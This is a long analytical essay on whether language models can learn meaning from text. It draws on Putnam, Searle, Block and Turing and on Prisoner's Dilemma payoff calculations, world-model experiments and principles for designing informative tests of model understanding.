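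A harder objection is that the same pattern of relations can fit different things. The philosopher Hilary Putnam imagined Twin Earth, a planet just like ours except that the liquid in its rivers is XYZ instead of H₂O. Before anyone knew chemistry, people on both planets would have drawn the same inferences from "water is wet" or "I need water", yet they were talking about different liquids. Coelho Mollo and Millière add that some mapping between two structured sets is trivially easy to find, so a match in structure cannot by itself determine what a representation is about. They allow an exception for words such as "and", whose role in inference may be all the meaning they have, but they think few words are like this. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) argues that even theories that explain meaning by inference must include some contact with the world, because people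 move from seeing a cat to saying "this is a cat", and from sentences to actions.

Piantadosi and Hill can accept most of this, since they count reference as part of some concepts' roles. But people meant something by "water" before they knew its composition, and later discoveries enriched a concept that already had meaning. This is a good reply if the question is whether text can teach inferential understanding, though it leaves open whether a model's words refer to anything.

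### Words that refer through a community

Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, reject the second line of the argument, that the data contain only form. The words in the data have histories, and according to externalism, which Putnam and Saul Kripke developed in the 1970s, those histories are largely what make words refer.

Suppose that ants crawling through sand happen to trace the sentence "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete". Luke, who is taking a logic class, texts you the same sentence, which repeats the only line he has read about Peano. The line is false, because Kurt Gödel proved the theorem. Luke has still said something about Peano, whereas the ants have said nothing. Mandelkern and Linzen think the difference is that Luke belongs to a community whose use of the name goes back to Peano. Luke's knowledge cannot explain it, because his only substantive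 belief about Peano fits Gödel better. Similarly, most people cannot tell an elm from a beech, but they refer to beeches when they say "beech", partly because they defer to people who can.

A language model may have read the same line about Peano as Luke. If the model belongs to the community, its word "Peano" refers to Peano, even though it has had no contact with him or anything else. Mandelkern and Linzen don't claim to prove that it belongs. They imagine someone named Izzy, who has lived since birth in a sensory deprivation chamber with a screen that shows him text and turns his brainwaves into messages. Izzy eventually writes "Get me out of here!" Most people would count him as a member of the community despite his isolation.

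But Izzy presumably wants to get out, and many of us count him in for that reason. Mandelkern and Linzen consider the objection that a speaker must intend to use a word as the community does. They answer that an implicit intention like a small child's should be enough, and leave open whether a language model could have one.

Even if a model's words could refer to things in the world, Bender and Koller's argument would lose little. Luke can refer to Peano while knowing almost nothing about him, so this kind of reference is no evidence of having learned anything. Mandelkern and Linzen acknowledge the difference in a footnote, saying that they ask whether a model's words bear a relation to the world, while Bender and Koller ask whether a model can learn that relation. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) draws a further distinction, which goes back to the philosopher Paul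 Grice, between the standing meaning of an expression and what a speaker intends to communicate by it. A word's history can supply the standing meaning but not the intent, which is the main concern of Bender and Koller's first line of argument.

*Beyond Hooking Onto the World* accepts the externalist point but finds it incomplete for another reason. A chain of past uses may link the word "Paris" to a city, but it doesn't explain how a model distinguishes Paris, France from Paris, Texas, or selects the facts relevant to a given conversation. Both abilities depend on something inside the model.

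### Internal states with a history and a function

Coelho Mollo and Millière deny the third line of the argument, that a learner who starts from form cannot get beyond it. They also think that Bender and Koller separate form from meaning too sharply. They take their theory of content from the philosophy of biology and cognitive science, and it sets two main conditions for an internal state to be about something.

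For a state to represent something, it must carry information about it, as smoke carries information about fire. But smoke doesn't represent fire, and it can't be wrong about it. The state must also have the function of carrying that information, which it gets if evolution or learning preserved it for doing so. For example, some neurons in the visual cortex respond to edges, and evolution kept them because this helped animals move around, so their function is to detect edges. When they respond to an illusory edge, they are wrong.

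Language models meet the first condition indirectly, because they learn from text written by people who deal with the world, and the world affects how those people write. Even the order of words can reflect the order of events, as in "Veni, vidi, vici". Most people's knowledge of enriched uranium is also indirect, yet nobody doubts that they are talking about uranium.

It is harder to establish that a model's internal states have the function of tracking facts. Pretraining rewards predicting the right token, a standard that lies wholly inside language, so Coelho Mollo and Millière rely mainly on post-training. If the people who judge a model's answers always prefer the more accurate of two, training will preserve internal states because they help the model get the facts right, which gives those states that function. The model can then misrepresent the world as well as choose an improbable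 word.

Real judges, however, reward answers they believe are right. This training would preserve a state that tracked what judges would accept just as well as one that tracked the truth, and the two differ whenever the judges are mistaken. The argument works better for automatic checks on programs and proofs, which don't depend on anyone's opinion. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’?*, agrees with Coelho Mollo and Millière about which kind of grounding matters, but argues that how to achieve it remains unsolved.

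The theory may also attribute reference to too many systems. Wojciech Kryszak, commenting on a 2026 blog post in which Coelho Mollo and Millière summarise their argument, points out that engineers also tune an ordinary feedback controller until its internal states guide successful behaviour. Another commenter observes that a thermometer correlates with temperature without understanding it. These objections would defeat a claim that language models understand, but Coelho Mollo and Millière explicitly don't make that claim. They say that a system may have internal states about the world without having a mind. If they are right, a model trained in this way has reference, and whether it also understands in some other sense is a separate question.

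*Agentic Large Language Models* reports a view from the computer scientist Ellie Pavlick that fits all three replies. She argues that researchers should study a model's representations to find out whether they have the structure that grounding is supposed to provide, and not rely on thought experiments alone. Bender and Koller's argument was meant to make such a study unnecessary. It would succeed only if nothing in text or later training could produce the right internal states, and neither the octopus thought experiment nor the theorems establish that.

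### Strategic vocabulary

The dispute looks different for words such as "defect", "payoff" and "threat" than for colour words. Text contains some of the relations between colours, such as red being closer to orange than to green. Piantadosi and Hill cite a 2021 study in which a text-trained model recovered key parts of the geometry of colour. But someone blind from birth could know all such relations and still not know what red looks like, which most people would count as part of knowing the word.

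Learning "defect" from text alone doesn't seem to leave out anything similar. If a writer replaced "defect" with "blorp" and "cooperate" with "zib" throughout a book on the Prisoner's Dilemma, a careful reader could work out which was which. To blorp is to take the action that gives a player a higher payoff whatever the other player does, but leaves both worse off if both take it. This description uses only payoffs, choices and players. "Defect" in this sense is closer to "and" than to "red", although Coelho Mollo and Millière would be right to say that it isn't a purely logical word, since it describes something an agent does.

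We can say precisely how far relations determine the meaning of "payoff". If we replace every payoff u in a game with au + b, where a is positive, the expected payoff of each action changes in the same way, so the actions keep their order and every best response stays the same. With a = 10 and b = 7, the Prisoner's Dilemma payoffs of 0, 1, 3 and 5 become 7, 17, 37 and 57, and defecting is still best. The scale of the numbers and the location of zero don't matter, but it does matter whether higher numbers are better or worse. If the numbers are years in prison, a player wants fewer of them. Cooperating then means 3 years rather than 5 against a cooperator, and 0 rather than 1 against a defector, so cooperating is best in both cases.

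A learner can work out whether higher or lower payoffs are better from people's choices, which are widely described in text, but not from the numbers alone. Reading about players who try to get the 5 and complain about getting the 0 is enough. The learner would pick this up second hand, as most students do from a textbook.

The octopus, O, would find this vocabulary much easier to learn than the word "bear". Suppose that A and B pass the time by playing a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma over the telegraph, and agree to pay each other in coconuts after their rescue. Each round, both send C (cooperate) or D (defect) and then report the scores. The moves are signals on the cable, so O observes the game itself and not just a description of it. It could learn what each pair of letters scores, and that A usually sends D after B does. When O takes B's place and sends D, it actually defects, and A loses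 points.

This is close to the cases in which Coelho Mollo and Millière think pretraining alone may be enough for reference. In their blog post, they suggest this is most plausible in formally constrained domains such as board games, where a model that learns to predict legal moves may develop internal states that track the board. They also warn that what such states represent need not match human concepts. O might have a state for "A sends D after two Ds" that works very well for prediction but is not quite the idea of retaliation.

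O would still have no stake in the game. Losing every round doesn't affect how well it eats, and its only reason to prefer 5 to 0 is that B did. Developers can give a language model something like an aim by prompting it to maximise points or rewarding it for doing so, and it may then make the same choices as a player who wants to win. Piantadosi and Hill conceded in 2022 that models did not know the goals and desires behind people's words and could not simulate situations in which their own behaviour affects their surroundings. Having no stake is not much of an obstacle to working out a good move, since a chess commentator can do that for both sides.

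Bender and Koller's first line of argument has more force for "threat" than for "payoff". To threaten someone is to tell them that you will hurt them unless they do what you want, and the threat works only if they believe you and care about what they would lose. An onlooker can understand this, and perhaps so can a system that has learned how the words relate. But a player has to intend a threat to make one, and has to have something to lose to be threatened.

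An eavesdropper also has trouble learning what effects actions have. Suppose B defects mainly when A has already become hostile. O will see that hostility usually follows B's defections, but it cannot tell whether the defections made A more hostile. A player can find out by cooperating in the same situation and seeing what A does. Text often includes people's explanations of what caused what, which helps, but those explanations can be wrong and O cannot test them.

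How much this matters depends on how fully the rules describe the situation. In a game with a payoff table, the payoffs already define what each player wants, so a learner that has only read about wanting things is at little disadvantage. A diplomatic crisis has no such table, so a player has to judge how much a government fears humiliation compared with losing a province. A language model has to make that judgment from what people have written. Most human advisers have never been through such a crisis either, but they know from experience what humiliation feels like.

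## Whether good prediction requires a model of the players

Text may contain enough evidence to teach a system what "defect" means, but a system could fail to use it. Some prominent researchers think that predicting text very well forces a network to model whatever produced it. If they are right, a language model with a low enough loss on records of games must have some model of the players.

### The argument from prediction

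The best-known version of this argument comes from Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, in a conversation with Nvidia's head, Jensen Huang, the day after GPT-4's release. In the transcript, *OpenAI Chief Scientist Dr Ilya Sutskever* (2023), he describes a detective novel with a complicated plot, in which the detective is about to say the murderer's name on the last page. Sutskever argues that a reader has to understand the story to predict the next word well. He calls text "a projection of the world" and says that a network learns more about people's motivations as its predictions improve.

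Geoffrey Hinton, who taught Sutskever in Toronto, says more bluntly that to be really good at predicting the next word, "you have to understand what's being said. That's the only way." The statistician Andrew Gelman quotes this in *I disagree with Geoff Hinton regarding “glorified autocomplete”* (2023) and replies that he spends a lot of time in research meetings doing glorified autocomplete himself. Hinton later told a conference, as R&D World reported, that language models do more than autocomplete because they predict from features of the words in the context. This is a good argument against the view that a model stores a table of phrases, but the features could still be superficial.

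Sutskever believes the argument because prediction is a form of compression. Arithmetic coding can store a symbol in about −log₂ p bits, where p is the probability the predictor gave it. As *Language Modeling Is Compression* (2023) explains, minimising a language model's loss is therefore the same as minimising the size of the compressed text. Sutskever thinks that to compress data really well, a system must extract "all the hidden secrets which exist in it". He mentions an early OpenAI network that learned to predict the next character of Amazon reviews, in which one neuron came to track whether the review was favourable.

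Prediction and compression are exactly equivalent, but this equivalence doesn't determine which hidden patterns a given network will find. According to *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* (2026), the existing theorems describe idealised predictors and don't yet provide guarantees for actual language models.

The detective novel also shows how weak the incentive can be. A reader who considers six suspects equally likely has a loss of log₂ 6, or about 2.6 bits, on the murderer's name. In a novel of 100,000 tokens, solving the crime lowers the average loss by about 0.00003 bits per token. A network could get part of that reduction by learning that the murderer is rarely the first suspect.

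### What the copying rule is worth

Records of games make it possible to calculate what a predictor gains from each thing it learns. One example is the altered Prisoner's Dilemma from the start of the report, in which defecting against a cooperator yields 2 instead of 5. Suppose the recorded players copy their opponent's last move 90% of the time, and half of all moves are cooperative.

A predictor that uses only the overall frequencies gives each move a probability of 0.5, so its loss is 1 bit per move. A predictor that uses the copying rule gives 0.9 to the opponent's last move and 0.1 to the other one. Its average loss is

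−0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1 ≈ 0.14 + 0.33 = 0.47 bits per move

A thousand moves therefore take up about 470 bits instead of 1,000. Training will push a network hard towards the rule, and no predictor can do better than the rule on these records, because the departures from it are random. Sutskever and Hinton are right that good prediction forces the network to find something that frequencies alone don't reveal.

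The rule "copy the last move" contains no payoffs, aims or beliefs. If the records used "a" and "b" in place of C and D, the rule and its loss would stay the same. One player might copy to punish defection, another because she expects her opponent to repeat himself and wants the best response, and a third out of habit. All three leave the same record, so representing a player's actual reason would not lower a predictor's loss.

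This problem is general. *When Do Neural Networks Learn World Models?* (Zhang, Chen and Chen, 2025) starts from an older theorem showing that, without further assumptions, different sets of hidden causes can fit the same data equally well. *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models* (Liang, 2025) points out that with enough observations of every case, a lookup table comes close to the lowest error any method can achieve.

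### Changing the payoffs

Now suppose each player expects the opponent to repeat their last move, and chooses the best response 90% of the time. In the altered game, this leads players to copy the opponent's last move, because cooperation is the best response to cooperation and defection is the best response to defection. With other payoffs, the same reasoning produces different behaviour.

| Game | What players do 90% of the time | Loss of the copying rule | Loss of a rule based on incentives |
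|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma with 5 lowered to 2 | Copy the opponent's last move | 0.47 | 0.47 |
| Ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma | Defect | 0.72 | 0.47 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma with the payoffs of 0 and 1 swapped | Do the opposite of the opponent's last move | 3.00 | 0.47 |

In the last game, a lone cooperator gets 1 and two defectors get nothing, so the best response is to defect against a cooperator and cooperate with a defector. The copying rule does three times worse in this game than tossing a coin. A predictor that calculates the best response from the payoffs scores the same in all three games.

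A predictor with a separate rule for each game could fit the training records as well as one that uses the incentive rule, so we need to test them on payoffs that were not in those records. If the four payoffs can be any four different whole numbers from 0 to 9, there are 5,040 possible payoff tables. The incentive rule handles all of them with two comparisons, one for each move the opponent might make, while a list of separate rules needs an entry for each table.

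Even when the payoffs are new, a predictor can do well on long records without representing the players' incentives. Whatever the payoffs, each player in this example follows one of four patterns: nearly always cooperating, nearly always defecting, copying the other player, or doing the opposite. A predictor could ignore the payoffs, give each pattern a weight of one quarter, and shift the weight towards whichever fits the moves so far. Over the whole record, its log loss would be at most log₂ 4, or 2 bits, higher than if it had known the pattern from the start. For a record of 100 moves, that is at most 0.02 bits per move on average. A predictor that represents incentives has a clear advantage only in the first few moves.

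The unusual cases must also be common enough to affect the loss. If one record in a thousand came from the game with swapped payoffs and the rest from the game with copying, the copying rule's average loss would rise by only about 0.0025 bits. Representing beliefs separately would not improve prediction on these records either, because players always expect their opponent to repeat the last move. It would help only if the records included cases in which a player was mistaken about the opponent's last move or had some other reason to expect a change.

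People's actual play looks rather like this example. In *Predicting Cooperation with Learning Models*, Fudenberg and Karreskog Rehbinder (2024) assume that payoffs and experience affect only the first round of each match. After that, players in their model repeat a shared move, and if their moves differed, each cooperates about a third of the time. With data from 161 laboratory sessions, this model predicted cooperation rates at least as well as flexible machine-learning algorithms. Payoffs still mattered a great deal. Cooperation averaged 10.5% where the payoffs and the chance of another round could not support it in equilibrium, and 53.6% where conditions were most favourable. Under conditions absent from the training data, every method predicted less well, but this model beat the algorithms that had no model of the players.

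Incentives matter more when players have no previous move to copy. In *Capturing the Complexity of Human Strategic Decision-Making with Machine Learning*, Zhu, Peterson and colleagues (2024) generated 2,416 games with varied payoffs and collected 93,460 decisions from people who got no feedback between games. They scored each theory on a scale from 0%, for random guessing, to 100%, for a neural network trained on the same decisions. Nash equilibrium scored 24%. A theory in which people dislike risk and make a noisy best response, without much thought about the opponent's reasoning, scored 82%. The score rose to 97% when the amount of noise and the depth of reasoning could vary with the game.

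These results suggest that a predictor of human choices gains a lot by representing incentives. They don't show that the neural network computed beliefs and best responses internally, only that a formula that computes them gives similar predictions. They also show that a good model of the players differs from a good theory of the game, because the model has to include people's mistakes. Sutskever told the podcaster Patel that a predictor of people could do more than imitate them, because one could ask a good enough network what a person with great insight would do. This would work if the network had learned how insight changes people's choices, and not just which choices are common.

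### Variety, simplicity and capacity

Many rules can fit the same records, so which one a network learns depends on which is easiest for it to learn. Zhang and his co-authors analyse a network that always finds the simplest solution. They measure a function's complexity by how many inputs it has to combine at once. For a single prediction task, they prove that predicting directly from the data is never more complex than working out the hidden causes first. If such a network only had to predict moves in one game, representing the players' aims would not make its solution simpler.

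With many tasks, the network can infer the hidden causes once and reuse them. In the theorem, this is worthwhile when it reduces the tasks' total complexity by more than d², where d is the number of hidden yes-or-no variables. With four such variables, d² is 16, so 17 tasks are enough if each becomes one unit simpler. Predicting text about a game involves many tasks. Besides the moves, a model has to predict what players say to each other, what they complain about afterwards and what spectators expect. Knowing the players' aims helps with all of these.

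Zhang and colleagues also prove that, as the number of tasks grows without limit, the simplest solution recovers the true hidden variables, apart from their order and signs. The proof assumes that simple tasks are more common than they would be if all possible tasks were equally likely, and that the answer to some tasks is itself a hidden variable. Ordinary writing contains something similar to the latter, as when a player says "I defected because I thought she would". Real networks tend towards simple solutions but aren't guaranteed to find the simplest, so the theorem makes Sutskever's argument more plausible without proving it for any actual model.

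Experiments show the same competition between rules. Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025, *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*) trained small networks on several kinds of task, including sequences of balls drawn from urns with different mixtures of colours. A network could predict the next ball by memorising the urns in its training data and working out which one the sequence came from, or by counting the colours so far, which works for any urn. Networks trained on few urns memorised them, while those trained on many learned to count.

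Wurgaft and colleagues predicted the balance between the two strategies almost perfectly with a formula that has three fitted constants:

log odds of memorising = γN^(1−α) × ΔL − extra complexity of memorising

N is the amount of training, and ΔL is how much lower the loss is for memorising than for counting. The third constant adjusts the complexity term. Early in training, the network follows the simpler general rule. With a moderate number of urns, longer training then shifts it to memorising, so its training loss improves as it gets worse at new urns. Wider networks also memorised more. A lower loss can therefore mean that a network has moved further from a general rule, the opposite of what one would expect from Sutskever's argument. With enough variety, though, the shift to memorising may take so long that it never happens in practice, and language models learn from extremely varied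 text.

### Planets and Othello boards

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a network that predicts planetary orbits learns the physics behind them. They trained a network with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated sequences. Its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in the planets' positions, even in solar systems it had not seen. They then trained it further on a small sample of gravitational forces and asked what law its other force predictions followed. The law they found was nonsensical and changed with each sample of solar systems.

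Vafa and colleagues got a related result with the board game Othello. Their networks nearly always predicted legal moves, but when adapted to new tasks, they tended to treat different positions alike if the same moves were legal in both. Predicting a legal move doesn't require tracking the whole board, so the networks often recovered only as much of it as they needed for that prediction.

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) trace the failure with the planets to details of the set-up. The earlier network had divided each coordinate into 7,000 separate tokens, and it started with no information that neighbouring tokens stood for nearby places. Liu and colleagues switched to continuous coordinates and added noise during training to keep errors from building up. What the network learned then depended on how many past positions it was given. With a long stretch of the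 orbit, it fitted an ellipse and continued the curve, much as Johannes Kepler did. With only the most recent positions, it developed a representation of the forces, as in Isaac Newton's theory.

An ellipse predicts an undisturbed orbit well, but it doesn't help if a spacecraft fires its engine. Similarly, a predictor with a long game history can continue the players' pattern, while one with a short history has to rely on the payoffs. The experiment by Liu and colleagues shows that a network can learn the underlying process from prediction alone, but that excellent predictions don't prove it has.

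### Systems that must cope with change

Some theorems do imply that a system must model the underlying process, but they assume more than low prediction error. In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) prove that an agent whose decisions are always nearly optimal, across many different changes to its surroundings, must have learned an approximate causal model of how the data arise. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) traces the idea back to a 1970 theorem that every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system.

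The proofs extract the model from the agent's choices. Similarly, if a predictor of game records stays accurate whatever the payoffs are, an experimenter can change them one at a time and learn from its predictions how payoffs affect play, so the predictor must contain that information. But a lookup table covering all 5,040 payoff tables would also stay accurate, so the result doesn't show how the system organises the information. No realistic training set would cover every case, which counts against the lookup table.

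Describing a system as if it had beliefs and aims does not show what it has learned, even if the description fits its behaviour. *General agents contain world models* (2025) notes that one can assign a world model and a set of preferences even to an agent that chooses entirely at random.

Opponents are an especially difficult source of change because they can react to the predictor. Mohri, Sanford and colleagues (2026), in *Next-Token Prediction and Regret Minimization*, study a decision-maker who uses a next-token predictor to forecast an opponent's moves and is given the payoffs separately. If the predictor has learned the opponent's habits perfectly, best responses to its forecasts do at least as well on average as any fixed move. But for every such predictor, there is a game and a sequence of opponent moves against which these responses do badly. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, an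 opponent who can work out the forecast can also work out the reply and beat it every time.

Mohri and colleagues prove that a decision-maker can do well over a long game without understanding the opponent. It is enough to predict by counting past moves and to add the right amount of randomness to the responses. The average payoff then comes close to that of the best fixed move, whatever the opponent does.

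## Whether correct play could prove understanding

Mohri and colleagues described one way to play well without understanding. In the early 1980s two philosophers argued for the stronger conclusion that no behaviour, however good, is enough for understanding or intelligence. If they are right, even a perfect record in games would not prove understanding, though it might still be good evidence of it, depending on what else could have produced the record.

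### The Chinese room

In the 1970s Roger Schank's group at Yale wrote programs that answered questions about simple stories. In one kind of story, a man's hamburger arrives burnt and he storms out of the restaurant without paying. A reader asked whether he ate the hamburger will say no, although that isn't in the story. The programs could give answers like this too, and some researchers held that such a program literally understood the story.

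In *Minds, brains, and programs*, Searle (1980) imagines being locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing that is meaningless to him and rules in English for matching the symbols by their shapes. He follows the rules and passes symbols out. The people outside know that the batches contain a story and questions about it, and they find his answers as good as a native speaker's. Searle still understands no Chinese, and he argues that a computer running the same program has nothing that he lacks.

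Searle's Chinese room could also play the altered Prisoner's Dilemma, in which defecting against a cooperator yields 2 instead of 5. Searle would receive symbols for the payoffs and the opponent's likely move, make the comparisons the rules specify, and pass out the symbol for C or D. He could find the best response every time without knowing that he was playing a game.

One objection to Searle's example, the systems reply, is that the man is only one part of a system that includes the rules and the scratch paper, and that the system as a whole understands. Searle answers that the man could memorise the rules and do all the work in his head. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese.

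The computer scientist John McCarthy (1980) argues in *Comments on Searle's "Minds, Brains and Programs"* that this doesn't follow. He calls the man Mr Hyde and the process the man carries out in his head Dr Jekyll. According to McCarthy, Hyde doesn't understand Chinese, but Jekyll does, provided that certain other conditions for understanding hold. McCarthy is right that a process can have properties that the person carrying it out lacks. Someone who works through a chess program by hand might play a brilliant defence without knowing the rules of chess. This shows that Searle's step is invalid, but it doesn't show that Jekyll understands. Searle complains that the only reason to believe in a second mind is that the answers are right, and whether right answers are enough is the point in dispute.

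The robot reply is that the computer would understand if it controlled a robot with a camera and limbs. Searle says this concedes that handling symbols is not enough. He then imagines himself inside the robot, unaware that some of the symbols come from the camera and others move the legs, and concludes that the robot understands nothing. This argument is weaker than his answer about the story program, at least if understanding means reference. On Coelho Mollo and Millière's theory, what an internal state refers to depends on its history and function, which a man inside the robot doesn't need to know.

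Searle would find it rational to credit a robot with a mind if it behaved like a person across a wide range of situations and he knew nothing about how it worked. He would change his view on learning that it ran a formal program. His argument therefore applies equally to a program that models its opponent perfectly and to one that recites stock answers, and no score in a game could count for or against the argument.

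### Block's table of conversations

Ned Block's example is more useful to a tester because it depends on which program the machine runs. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, Block (1981) imagines programmers who list every typed conversation of up to an hour in which one party always says something sensible. Each time a person types a sentence, the machine finds the listed conversations that begin with all the lines so far, picks one at random and types its next line. The programmers might choose the answers that Block's Aunt Bertha would give.

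Block describes a machine that could converse sensibly for an hour about anything, yet he says it has "the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of the pun. He compares the machine to Jones, who plays brilliant chess against two grandmasters at once by relaying each one's moves to the other.

Block concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on what produces it. He thinks Martians who thought very differently from us could be intelligent, and so could a machine with general methods for learning and solving problems. He rules out only processes that merely echo somebody else's intelligence.

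The table would be too large to build. Block supposes that there are 10¹⁵ meaningful sentences of 20 words and that an hour's conversation contains 100 of them, which makes 10¹⁵⁰⁰ possible strings, more than the number of particles in the universe. He replies that the machine only has to be logically possible, because he is arguing against a definition of intelligence. That is a good answer to someone who defines intelligence as the capacity to respond sensibly, but it matters less to a tester who wants to know what probably produced the answers in front of her, because she can rule out a table too large to exist.

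### Understanding as flexible success

The opposing tradition holds that understanding consists in behaving successfully across a wide enough range of situations. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) argued that answering "Can machines think?" by how people use the words would require something like a Gallup poll. He proposed replacing the question with a test, now named after him, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. He compared this to an oral examination, which can show whether a candidate understands a subject or has learnt it parrot-fashion.

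Gilbert Ryle gave a philosophical basis for treating understanding as an ability in 1949. In an example of his that Block reports, to call a glass brittle is to say that it breaks easily, without naming a cause. Understanding the Prisoner's Dilemma might likewise just be the ability to choose well, explain the choice, notice other players' mistakes and adjust when the payoffs change. Daniel Dennett later argued that a system has beliefs and aims if people can reliably predict what it does by treating it as a rational agent that has them.

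Teachers judge their pupils by their success, and this standard avoids requiring something extra that no one could observe. Block's machine is the main difficulty. Defenders can require that the success not depend on a store that grows exponentially with the length of the conversation. Block points out that this is a condition on the machine's inner workings, so anyone who adds it has accepted his conclusion. *Behaviorism and psychologism*, a later reply to Block, argues instead that the machine's linguistic behaviour, not its inner process, shows that it lacks intelligence.

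The disagreement makes little practical difference to a tester. Turing's examiner asks follow-up questions because a candidate who has memorised answers won't have one for every question. Block's example gives testers the same reason to look for cases that no feasible store of answers could cover.

### Tables and rules in a repeated game

A game needs a much smaller table than a conversation. Each round of a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma has four possible outcomes, so there are 4ᵏ possible histories of k rounds. A table with a move for every history of up to 20 rounds needs

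1 + 4 + 4² + … + 4²⁰ = (4²¹ − 1) / 3 ≈ 1.47 × 10¹² entries

That is about 1.5 trillion, or eight times the number of parameters in GPT-3. Writing out all the histories would take nearly 60 trillion letters, which is comparable to a very large training set. A language model is very unlikely to have learned such a table from ordinary text.

A player that always makes the same move after the same history needs far fewer entries, because it never meets a history containing a move it wouldn't have made. Only the opponent's moves can vary, which leaves 2²¹ − 1 histories, or about 2.1 million, few enough for a phone to store. A tester can catch a player that relies on this smaller table by starting from an invented mid-game history that includes moves the player wouldn't have made.

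But a player may not need a big table. A rule based only on the last round has four entries, one for each of CC, CD, DC and DD, plus an opening move. There are 32 such rules, and one is to cooperate first and then copy the opponent's last move.

Suppose the opponent also plays this way for 20 rounds, with the standard payoffs. The four-entry copying rule leads to mutual cooperation throughout and scores 60. A player who plans ahead will realise that the opponent cannot punish a defection in the last round, and so will cooperate 19 times, then defect and score 62, the highest score possible. The copying rule gets 97% of that, so the total score is very weak evidence of which process produced it. The final move is much stronger evidence, but advice to defect in the last round is common in writing about game theory, and a player could have memorised it.

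A language model may also work in a way that falls between a lookup table and a general method. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, describes a translation system that has not encountered the word "kitty" but matches its letter pairs with those of "kitten" and outputs *chaton*. Some critics think language models retrieve answers in this approximate way. Yetman replies that a system that sorts its inputs by shared features already represents those features. He also cites a network trained on Othello games with a quarter of the game tree missing, which still predicted legal moves 99.98% of the time on ordinary games.

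Whether correct play shows understanding depends on which features the system uses. One player might group games by whether their descriptions mention prisoners, and another by which payoffs are larger. Both can handle games they have never seen, but they will disagree about a story with prisoners in which cooperating gives the highest payoff.

### Why failure is ambiguous too

A player can also do badly at something it is able to do. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, define performance as how closely a system's behaviour meets a standard of success, and competence as its computational capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions. A student who cheats performs well without competence, and one who panics may perform badly despite being competent. As *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* points out, sceptics usually use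 the distinction to discount a model's successes, but it also applies to failures.

Research on animals has many such cases. Voudouris, Cheke and Schulz, in *Bringing comparative cognition approaches to AI systems*, describe early experiments in which dogs failed to find a reward after an experimenter had hidden it in a container and moved it to a new place. The dogs seemed unable to track hidden objects, but later work showed that the container had distracted them, and other tasks now suggest that they do have this ability.

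Language models often miscount the letters in "strawberry", which they may receive as three tokens. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) compares this to a problem of perception rather than of thought. Similarly, Voudouris and colleagues report that dividing long numbers into tokens from right to left greatly improves models' arithmetic. A game with payoffs in the hundreds of millions might therefore test how a model reads numbers more than how it reasons about opponents.

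Prompts are another source of error. If a payoff table doesn't make clear whether the numbers are points or years in prison, a player may reasonably minimise them. Millière and Rathkopf add that a model may fail when it has to answer at once but succeed when it can write out intermediate steps. They also note that memorised answers can interfere with a general method, citing small networks that had formed a general procedure for a type of addition but kept making errors on new sums until training removed the memorised answers.

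A model that can compare payoffs might still answer "defect" when that is wrong, because the answer is so common in text about the Prisoner's Dilemma. Its score would then understate its competence. But if the model regularly gives the stock answer instead of comparing the payoffs, it can't be relied on to use that ability, which is a real shortcoming.

Nash equilibrium can be a misleading standard for judging understanding in strategic games. It predicted people's choices poorly in the 2,416 games studied by Zhu, Peterson and colleagues, so a model that misses the equilibrium may be doing no worse than a person, and may even be doing better. In rock-paper-scissors, the equilibrium is to choose each move at random a third of the time, which breaks even on average against any opponent. But if an opponent plays rock 60% of the time and the other moves 20% each, always playing paper wins 60%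 of rounds and loses 20%. A player who does this has understood more about the opponent than one who keeps to the equilibrium.

If every failure could be blamed on some obstacle, no test would ever count against a model. The remedy is to remove the supposed obstacle and test again. A dispute about analogies shows how this might work. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, who wrote the survey of the understanding debate with Krakauer, describes it in *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, which is based on her lecture at a 2025 conference. GPT-3 had matched or beaten people on questions like "If 'abc' changes to 'abd', what does 'pqrs' change to?" Mitchell and Martha Lewis then rearranged the alphabet and found that people did about as well as before, while GPT models did much worse.

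According to Millière and Rathkopf, the original researchers replied that the new puzzles require counting positions in the alphabet, which the models did badly without a tool. If so, helping the models count should close most of the gap, and if it doesn't, the failure is evidence about their ability to reason by analogy.

### What makes a test informative

A result favours one explanation over another only if it was more probable under the first. Suppose one player works out each answer but makes a mistake one time in ten, and another always answers "defect". In ten ordinary Prisoner's Dilemmas, the first player gets a perfect score with probability 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35, and the second always gets one. A perfect score is therefore nearly three times as probable from the player who always answers "defect" as from the one who reasons.

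If cooperation is the best response in five of the ten games, the player who always defects gets exactly five right. The player who works out the best response has about a 74% chance of getting at least nine right, compared with about 1% for someone tossing a coin. These games are no harder than the others, but the explanations now predict different results.

A tester therefore has to name the rival explanation before designing the test. The table lists six further features of an informative test and the rival explanation or error each one addresses.

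| Feature of the test | What it helps to rule out |
|---|---|
| Payoffs that don't appear in training text | The player remembers the answer to this game |
| The same game in new words | Familiar wording prompts a stock answer |
| Separate measurement of beliefs and choices | The player chose well without forecasting the opponent, or forecast well and ignored the forecast |
| Opponents that change | A fixed rule happened to suit one opponent |
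| Predictions fixed in advance | The researcher chose an interpretation to fit the results |
| A human comparison group | The task is confusing, or the standard is one that people don't meet either |

The correct alternative explanation for a success can be hard to think of. Clever Hans, a German horse of the early 1900s, seemed to do arithmetic by tapping a hoof, and the original investigators found no trick. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst then discovered that Hans was reading people's expressions, because the horse failed when the questioner didn't know the answer or when he couldn't see the questioner's face. A prompt can also contain cues to the answer, for instance by describing the opponent as ruthless.

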